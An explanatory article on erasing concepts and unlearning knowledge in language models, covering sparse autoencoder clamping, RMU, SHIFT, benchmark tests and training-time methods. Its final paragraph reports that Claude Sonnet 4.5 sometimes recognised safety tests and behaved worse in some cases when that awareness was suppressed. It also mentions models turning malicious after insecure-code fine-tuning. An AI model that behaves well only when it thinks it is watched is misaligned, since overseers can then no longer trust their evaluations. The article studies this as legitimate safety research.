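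He and colleagues adapted LEACE to the weaker meaning by removing only the covariance that remains within each class of the second concept. They tested it on image models, using chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand to detect a collapsed lung without revealing whether the patient had a chest tube. Of the X-rays that showed a tube, 88% also showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the rest. The new method recovered most of the diagnostic performance that a linear classifier lost under ordinary LEACE. Among patients with the same diagnosis, it left about as much information about the tube as LEACE did, so its benefit in practice was mainly the smaller loss of diagnostic performance.

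Neither meaning works when one concept is part of another's definition. A mother is a female parent, so better training data could not remove the link between "mother" and "female". The method of He and colleagues needs examples of all four combinations of the two concepts, but the definition rules out one of them, a mother who is not female.

An eraser that removes "female" can leave at most the "parent" part of "mother". It also cannot remove "mother" while keeping both "female" and "parent", because "mother" can be inferred from those two together. For definitional entanglement, a researcher therefore has to specify in advance which parts of the larger concept should survive. A clean removal of "female" would make the activations for mothers and fathers indistinguishable while keeping both distinct from those for people without children. A test that listed "mother" among the concepts to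 preserve would wrongly count this as a failure.

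## Does removing features remove knowledge or behaviour from the model?

Erasing a concept from one layer's activations does not guarantee that the model stops using it, because later layers may reconstruct it from what is left. This matters to a developer who wants a chatbot without knowledge of biological weapons, or a hiring system that ignores gender, because both goals concern the whole model. An edit can change the model's answers by removing information the model needs, or by pushing it towards different answers while leaving the knowledge in place. Counting wrong answers alone does not show which of these happened.

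### One biology feature and a question about bats

In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to remove biology knowledge from two small Google chatbots, Gemma 2B and its successor Gemma 2 2B. They measured the knowledge with WMDP-bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as viral vectors and bioterrorism. Gemma 2B got 44% right, but some of those answers were probably lucky, since guessing alone would get 25%. The researchers therefore tested each question with its four options in all 24 possible orders and kept only the questions that the model answered correctly every time, which left 172 for Gemma 2B.

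One dictionary feature in the middle of Gemma 2B fires on text about natural selection, mutation and adaptation. Farrell and colleagues tested it on a question about why bats in captivity carry less antibiotic resistance than bats living near people. The feature fired mainly on the correct option, A, which mentions selective pressure from human activity. They then clamped the feature to a series of values wherever it was active.

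| Feature held at | Gemma's answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | A, with a probability above 99% |
| −5 | Almost unchanged |
| −10 to −15 | A becomes less likely and C more likely |
| −18 to −20 | C, with a probability above 99% |

Setting the feature to zero, the usual meaning of "removing" it, had no effect. The researchers recorded a maximum activation of about 11 for this feature on the biology text, and the clamp that worked pushed the model nearly twice as far in the opposite direction.

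The edited Gemma also became almost certain of a wrong answer, whereas a model that had lost the answer would spread its probability over the four options. When the researchers reordered the options, the edited model got 19 of the 24 versions wrong. That is close to the 18 expected from guessing, but for other features and questions the number ranged from 2 to 24. Farrell and colleagues point out that an edit might destroy the old information or replace it with something else, and they don't know which is easier or more desirable.

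The choice of feature mattered. Holding the biology feature as low as −30 did not lower Gemma's score on unrelated questions. Randomly chosen features that fired on the same question either did not change the answer or changed it with large side effects.

### Ten features compared with fine-tuning

To remove more than one topic, the researchers needed more features. They counted how often each feature fired on biology text and on Wikipedia articles, discarded those that fired too often on Wikipedia (on more than 1% of tokens, for example), and chose the remaining features that fired most often on the biology text. In Gemma 2 2B, clamping 10 to 20 of these features to negative values made the model fail a significant proportion of the biology questions. Clamping 20 or 50 features harmed the model's predictions on ordinary web text more than clamping 10 did.

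They compared this with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a standard method that fine-tunes the weights of three layers. RMU trains the model to change the direction and length of its activations on dangerous text while keeping its activations on Wikipedia text as they were. Both methods could lower the biology score by similar amounts. The feature edit reduced accuracy more on unrelated multiple-choice questions, on subjects such as geography and American history, but did less damage to predictions on web text. Farrell and colleagues concluded that dictionaries or editing methods would have to improve before feature editing could compete with fine-tuning.

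RMU doesn't cleanly remove knowledge either. After RMU, Gemma 2B chose option A on 62% of questions, compared with 25% before. Farrell and colleagues also describe an experiment by Arditi and Chughtai, who recovered a significant fraction of the lost knowledge by projecting a single direction out of an RMU model's activations. RMU seems to work partly by detecting dangerous text and adding a vector so large that it masks the rest of the residual stream.

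A negative clamp might work the same way. The encoder would detect biology, and any large push would then disrupt the answer. To test this, Farrell and colleagues kept the biology features' encoders but pushed along the directions of randomly chosen features instead. In Gemma 2 2B, this caused much less unlearning and did more damage. In Gemma 2B, the random directions worked just as well as the biology ones, so the "biology" label describes when the edit happens but is little guide to what it removes.

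The edit also doesn't change the weights, so the knowledge is still in them, and anyone who has the weights can run the model without the edit. The edit might still be useful for a model that people can only reach through a company's servers.

Several later projects build on this approach. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) argues for clamping features only when certain conditions hold, and *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) also makes the change while the model is in use. In *LLM Neurosurgeon*, Patil, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report that they reduced bias in targeted areas of Gemma 2 9B without altering its core functionality. The control with random directions has also become more systematic. *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) selects features by how much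 more strongly they fire on the text to forget than on the text to retain, and keeps the 64-dimensional subspace they span, out of 4,096 dimensions. To test whether this selection adds anything, it compares the subspace with 64 random directions and with the directions of 64 randomly chosen dictionary features.

### A classifier trained only on male professors and female nurses

The best-known success with removing features concerns behaviour rather than knowledge. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia 70M to tell from a short biography whether someone is a professor or a nurse. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women. They tested the classifier on a set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

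Their method is called Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming (SHIFT). They first estimated which dictionary features, at many places in the model, contributed most to the classifier's answers, and found 67. A person then looked at the texts that activated each feature and the tokens it promoted, and judged whether the feature was relevant to the task. This person rejected 55, including features that promote words associated with women, and the researchers set all 55 to zero. As an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the same biased biographies.

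The gender column below gives the share of biographies for which the prediction matched the person's gender, so 50% means the classifier doesn't rely on gender. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 neurons ablated, chosen using the balanced set | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
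| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Classifier trained on the balanced set | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

With retraining, SHIFT did about as well as a classifier trained on unbiased data. Removing neurons worked less well, even though the researchers used the balanced data to choose them.

Gender and profession had a correlation of 1 in the training data, so LEACE, fitted to those biographies, would have removed both. SHIFT avoids this by setting the gender features to zero and leaving the profession features in place. Suppose the classifier's score is 2g + p, where g is 1 for a woman and −1 for a man, p is 1 for a nurse and −1 for a professor, and a positive score means "nurse". Every biography in the training data scores 3 or −3, and the classifier labels them all correctly. A male nurse scores −2 + 1 = −1, so the classifier calls him a professor.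 If we set g to zero, he scores 1 and the answer is correct.

The training labels can't show that p is the right part to keep, because 3g and 3p would fit them equally well. SHIFT gets that information from the dictionaries and from the person reading the features. The dictionaries were trained without these labels and had separate features for gendered words and for the vocabulary of the two jobs. The person knew that a pronoun has nothing to do with being a nurse. The features can be correlated in the biased training set as long as they are separable in the model.

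The researchers later repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B and set 43 of 46 features to zero. The classifier's predictions then matched gender 51.5% of the time, down from 81.9%, but accuracy on profession rose only from 67.7% to 76.0%, and accuracy for the worst group was 50.0%. The ablation had therefore also damaged some useful information. Retraining on the biased biographies raised accuracy to 95.0% without bringing the gender bias back, presumably because the classifier could no longer use the gender features and had to rely on profession. Setting the same number of random features to zero had almost no effect on either model.

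A result near 50% shows that this classifier has stopped relying on gender. The edited activations may still contain information about gender, and testing for it would require training new classifiers on them.

### Was the task too easy?

A post on the Alignment Forum, *SHIFT relies on token level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, argues that the biographies are a poor test because most of the clues to gender are individual words such as "she" and "his". Ablating only the 10 rejected features found directly after the embedding, before any layer has processed the text, gave an accuracy of 85.6% and a worst-group accuracy of 72.3%. Ablating only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%.

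The post also describes a much simpler alternative, which is to delete pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and train a new classifier on what remains. With activations from an early layer, the classifier reached 93.7% accuracy, and 89.2% on the worst group. This matches SHIFT with retraining and needs no dictionary. At the layer Marks and colleagues used, accuracy was only 86.5%.

Deleting the words requires knowing beforehand that gender is the problem, whereas SHIFT is meant to reveal unwanted cues that nobody had thought of. Anyone who looked through these biographies, though, would soon have noticed that all the nurses were women. The critics don't think SHIFT is a bad method, but they would like to see it separate concepts that can't be found in single words, such as whether an answer is correct and whether it flatters the user. They knew of no research that had done so.

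Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, come closer to testing a model's own behaviour. They tested whether Gemma 2 9B could lose its demographic stereotypes and still recognise demographic groups, for example from names. Ablating features with a large estimated effect on the answer reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions and preserved the recognition of names. For bias about education, choosing features by correlation worked better. No way of choosing features was best for every bias, so a developer would have to check each bias separately.

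Removal is easier when nobody needs the removed information. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe LangSAE, which removes features associated with particular languages from text embeddings to improve multilingual search. A search engine can match texts by meaning without information about which language each one is in, but a chatbot needs that information to answer in the user's language.

### Scoring how well a dictionary removes things

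*SAEBench* turns these experiments into standard tests. Following Farrell and colleagues, its unlearning test clamps biology features to negative values and measures how far the score on biology questions falls. *AbsTopK* (2025), which uses the test, reports the strongest unlearning that keeps accuracy on general-knowledge questions above 0.99. That limit presumably applies to questions that the unedited model answers correctly. It prevents a dictionary from scoring well just by breaking the model, but the test doesn't show whether the model has lost the knowledge or has only been pushed towards wrong answers.

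Suppose five features each add 2 to a signal that a later layer uses, for a total of 10. Setting one feature to zero lowers the signal to 8. Making it contribute −8 instead lowers the signal to 0, although the other four features are still active. A strong negative push on one feature can therefore hide a concept that is spread over many, while zeroing removes the signal only if researchers have found all five features. For this reason, *SAEBench* uses zeroing in two further tests, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) developed from SHIFT in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*.

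Spurious correlation removal (SCR) repeats the SHIFT experiment without the human reader. It trains a probe on biased data, finds the features most important to the unwanted concept, sets them to zero and calculates

S = (A_ablated − A_biased) / (A_ideal − A_biased),

where each A is the accuracy on balanced data and A_ideal comes from a probe trained on the desired concept. For the original SHIFT result without retraining, this would be (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86.

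Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) measures whether an edit affects only the class it targets. It trains one probe per class (for example, one per profession) and sets the features for one class to zero. If zeroing the nurse features lowers the nurse probe's accuracy by 30 percentage points and the other probes' accuracy by 5, the score is the difference, 0.25.

To choose the features, Karvonen and colleagues give each one the score

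(d · P) × (average activation with the concept − average activation without it),

where d is the feature's direction and P is the probe's weights. A feature scores high if it fires more often or more strongly on the concept and also points in a direction that the probe reads. This ranking needs no language model to judge the labels, so it takes only seconds.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran both tests five times on one Gemma Scope dictionary with 65,000 features.

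| Features set to zero | SCR | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.17 | not listed |
| 50 | not listed | 0.09 |
| 500 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Even after 500 features were removed, the biased probe had made only about a third of the possible improvement. This is far below the 0.86 from the original SHIFT experiment, although that experiment used a different model, with dictionaries at many places in it.

We can't be sure, however, that the dictionary is to blame. Chanin trained four dictionaries and tested them repeatedly during training. With 500 features set to zero, the SCR and TPP scores fell as training went on, which would mean that training made the dictionaries worse. He also used artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. There, SCR with many ablated features gave worse scores to dictionaries that had recovered the true features better. The TPP score with 50 features averaged only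 0.094, and it varied so much from run to run that two dictionaries would have to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be meaningful.

Karvonen and colleagues had earlier found that both scores rose during training, but their runs were shorter and they zeroed up to 50 features. Chanin recommends against using either test to evaluate dictionaries, though he did not audit the unlearning test. *SAEBench* notes that simpler methods beat dictionaries on several of its tasks.

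### Why zeroing can leave the concept in place

A model may have more than one route to the same answer. Suppose two features, a and b, both indicate a virus and both have strength 1, and a later layer computes the smaller of 1 and a + b. The result is 1, and removing either feature alone leaves it at 1. Someone who tests the features one at a time will conclude that neither matters, although the model uses both. Lamsiyah and colleagues also warn of such redundant pathways.

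Later layers can also make up for the loss even if they contain no spare copy. McGrath and co-workers (2023) called this the Hydra effect. When they removed one attention layer from a language model, a later one often partly compensated. Some MLP layers near the output normally lower the score of the most likely token. When removing a layer had already lowered that score, these MLP layers lowered it less.

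Rescaling has a similar effect. If an activation of length 100 has perpendicular parts of length 80 and 60, removing the larger part leaves a length of 60. The next layer rescales the activation back to 100, so everything that remains becomes about 1.7 times as strong. A second trace of the concept, at strength 6, would grow to 10.

The dictionary may also have absorbed part of the concept into narrower features. Zeroing a general "virus" feature could then leave a feature for one particular virus untouched.

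Finally, part of the concept may be in the reconstruction error, which careful edits leave in place. In the dictionaries that Marks and colleagues trained for Pythia 70M, the error accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance. When they removed the error from the residual stream, the model did much worse on grammar tasks, so the error contained information the model used for those tasks. We can't tell from the error's size alone whether it contains a given concept.

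Ablation can still work in some cases. On the same grammar tasks, which involve choosing the right verb for a singular or plural subject, Marks and colleagues eliminated the model's ability by ablating only a few features, with all the reconstruction errors left in place. But those tasks have a single, measurable answer, and the ablation had to work only on a few fixed types of sentence. Knowledge of virology can come up in many more forms, and a researcher who wants to remove it has to block all of them.

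### Finding a fact and changing it are different problems

Causal tracing is a popular way to find where a model keeps a fact, which would seem to be the obvious place to edit it. Researchers add noise to the part of a prompt that names the subject, such as "The Eiffel Tower", so that the model no longer gives the right answer. They then restore the original activation at one layer and measure how much more likely the right answer becomes. A layer that restores most of the lost probability supposedly holds the fact.

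*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) compared where causal tracing locates facts with how well edits work at each layer. The editing methods ROME and MEMIT rewrite facts by changing MLP weights in fairly early layers, and they work well even for facts that causal tracing locates in other layers. An edit's success was essentially unrelated to where tracing had located the fact. This held across several models, datasets, and methods of locating and editing.

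One explanation is that information passes through many layers on its way to the output. A change at layer 6 alters what layer 17 receives, so it can override a fact that the model looks up at layer 17. Researchers therefore can't conclude from a successful edit that they have found where a fact is stored, or work out the best place to edit from the fact's location. The experiments mainly tested rewriting facts, but the mismatch is more worrying for removal, because an override can change the answer while the original fact remains in the model.

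One direct test for surviving knowledge is to train the edited model briefly and see how quickly the knowledge returns. Researchers have repeatedly found that brief fine-tuning restores much of what standard unlearning methods had apparently removed, sometimes even when the new training text is unrelated to the subject. The model could not plausibly have learned so much from so little training, so most of the knowledge must have remained after the edit. Farrell and colleagues' edit would be even easier to undo, since switching it off is enough to restore the knowledge.

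### Separating knowledge during training

A developer who plans the removal before training has more options, the simplest of which is to leave the unwanted material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and co-workers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data from which they had filtered text about biological threats. They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models for up to 10,000 steps on up to 300 million tokens of such text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by existing post-training methods, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. A filtered model can still use dangerous information if it is in the prompt.

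Filtering depends on recognising the unwanted text, and mistakes either let some of it through or discard useful material. Gradient routing, which Cloud and co-workers proposed in 2024, keeps the text but controls which weights can learn from it. During training, each example produces a gradient, a list of small changes to the weights that would improve the prediction. For text about viruses, for example, the developer blocks changes to all weights outside a reserved part of the network, then deletes that part after training. The developer doesn't have to search for the knowledge because training put it in a known place.

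The separation can work with imperfect labels. Once the reserved part has begun to specialise in viruses, it may also absorb what the model learns from virus texts the developer failed to label. Shilov and co-workers (2025) tested a stricter version, selective gradient masking, by training a small model on Wikipedia and removing biology. When some labels were wrong, it gave a better balance between forgetting biology and keeping other knowledge than filtering did. Restoring the biology took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as it did after RMU. However, the model was far smaller than commercial ones, and the developer still has to choose the subject before training begins.

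Features can also help during fine-tuning. Concept ablation fine-tuning (Casademunt et al., 2025) projects chosen directions out of the activations while the model learns a new task, so the model can't rely on those concepts to learn it, much as SHIFT's retrained classifier couldn't rely on gender. Casademunt and co-workers tested the method on models that start giving malicious answers to ordinary questions after learning to write insecure code. It made such answers about ten times rarer without changing the training data or harming performance on the task. The method prevents an unwanted behaviour from forming, which is easier than removing one the model already has.

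Developers also suppress representations temporarily to find out how a model would behave without them. Anthropic did this with representations related to being tested, as described in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. Claude sometimes remarked that a scenario looked artificial, so its good behaviour might have depended on recognising the test. When the researchers suppressed these representations and ran the tests again, harmful behaviour became more common in some cases. This is evidence that recognising a test affected Claude's behaviour, although strongly altering its activations could also have changed its behaviour in other ways. Claude may also still have been able to recognise some of the tests, for the same reasons that zeroing is unreliable.
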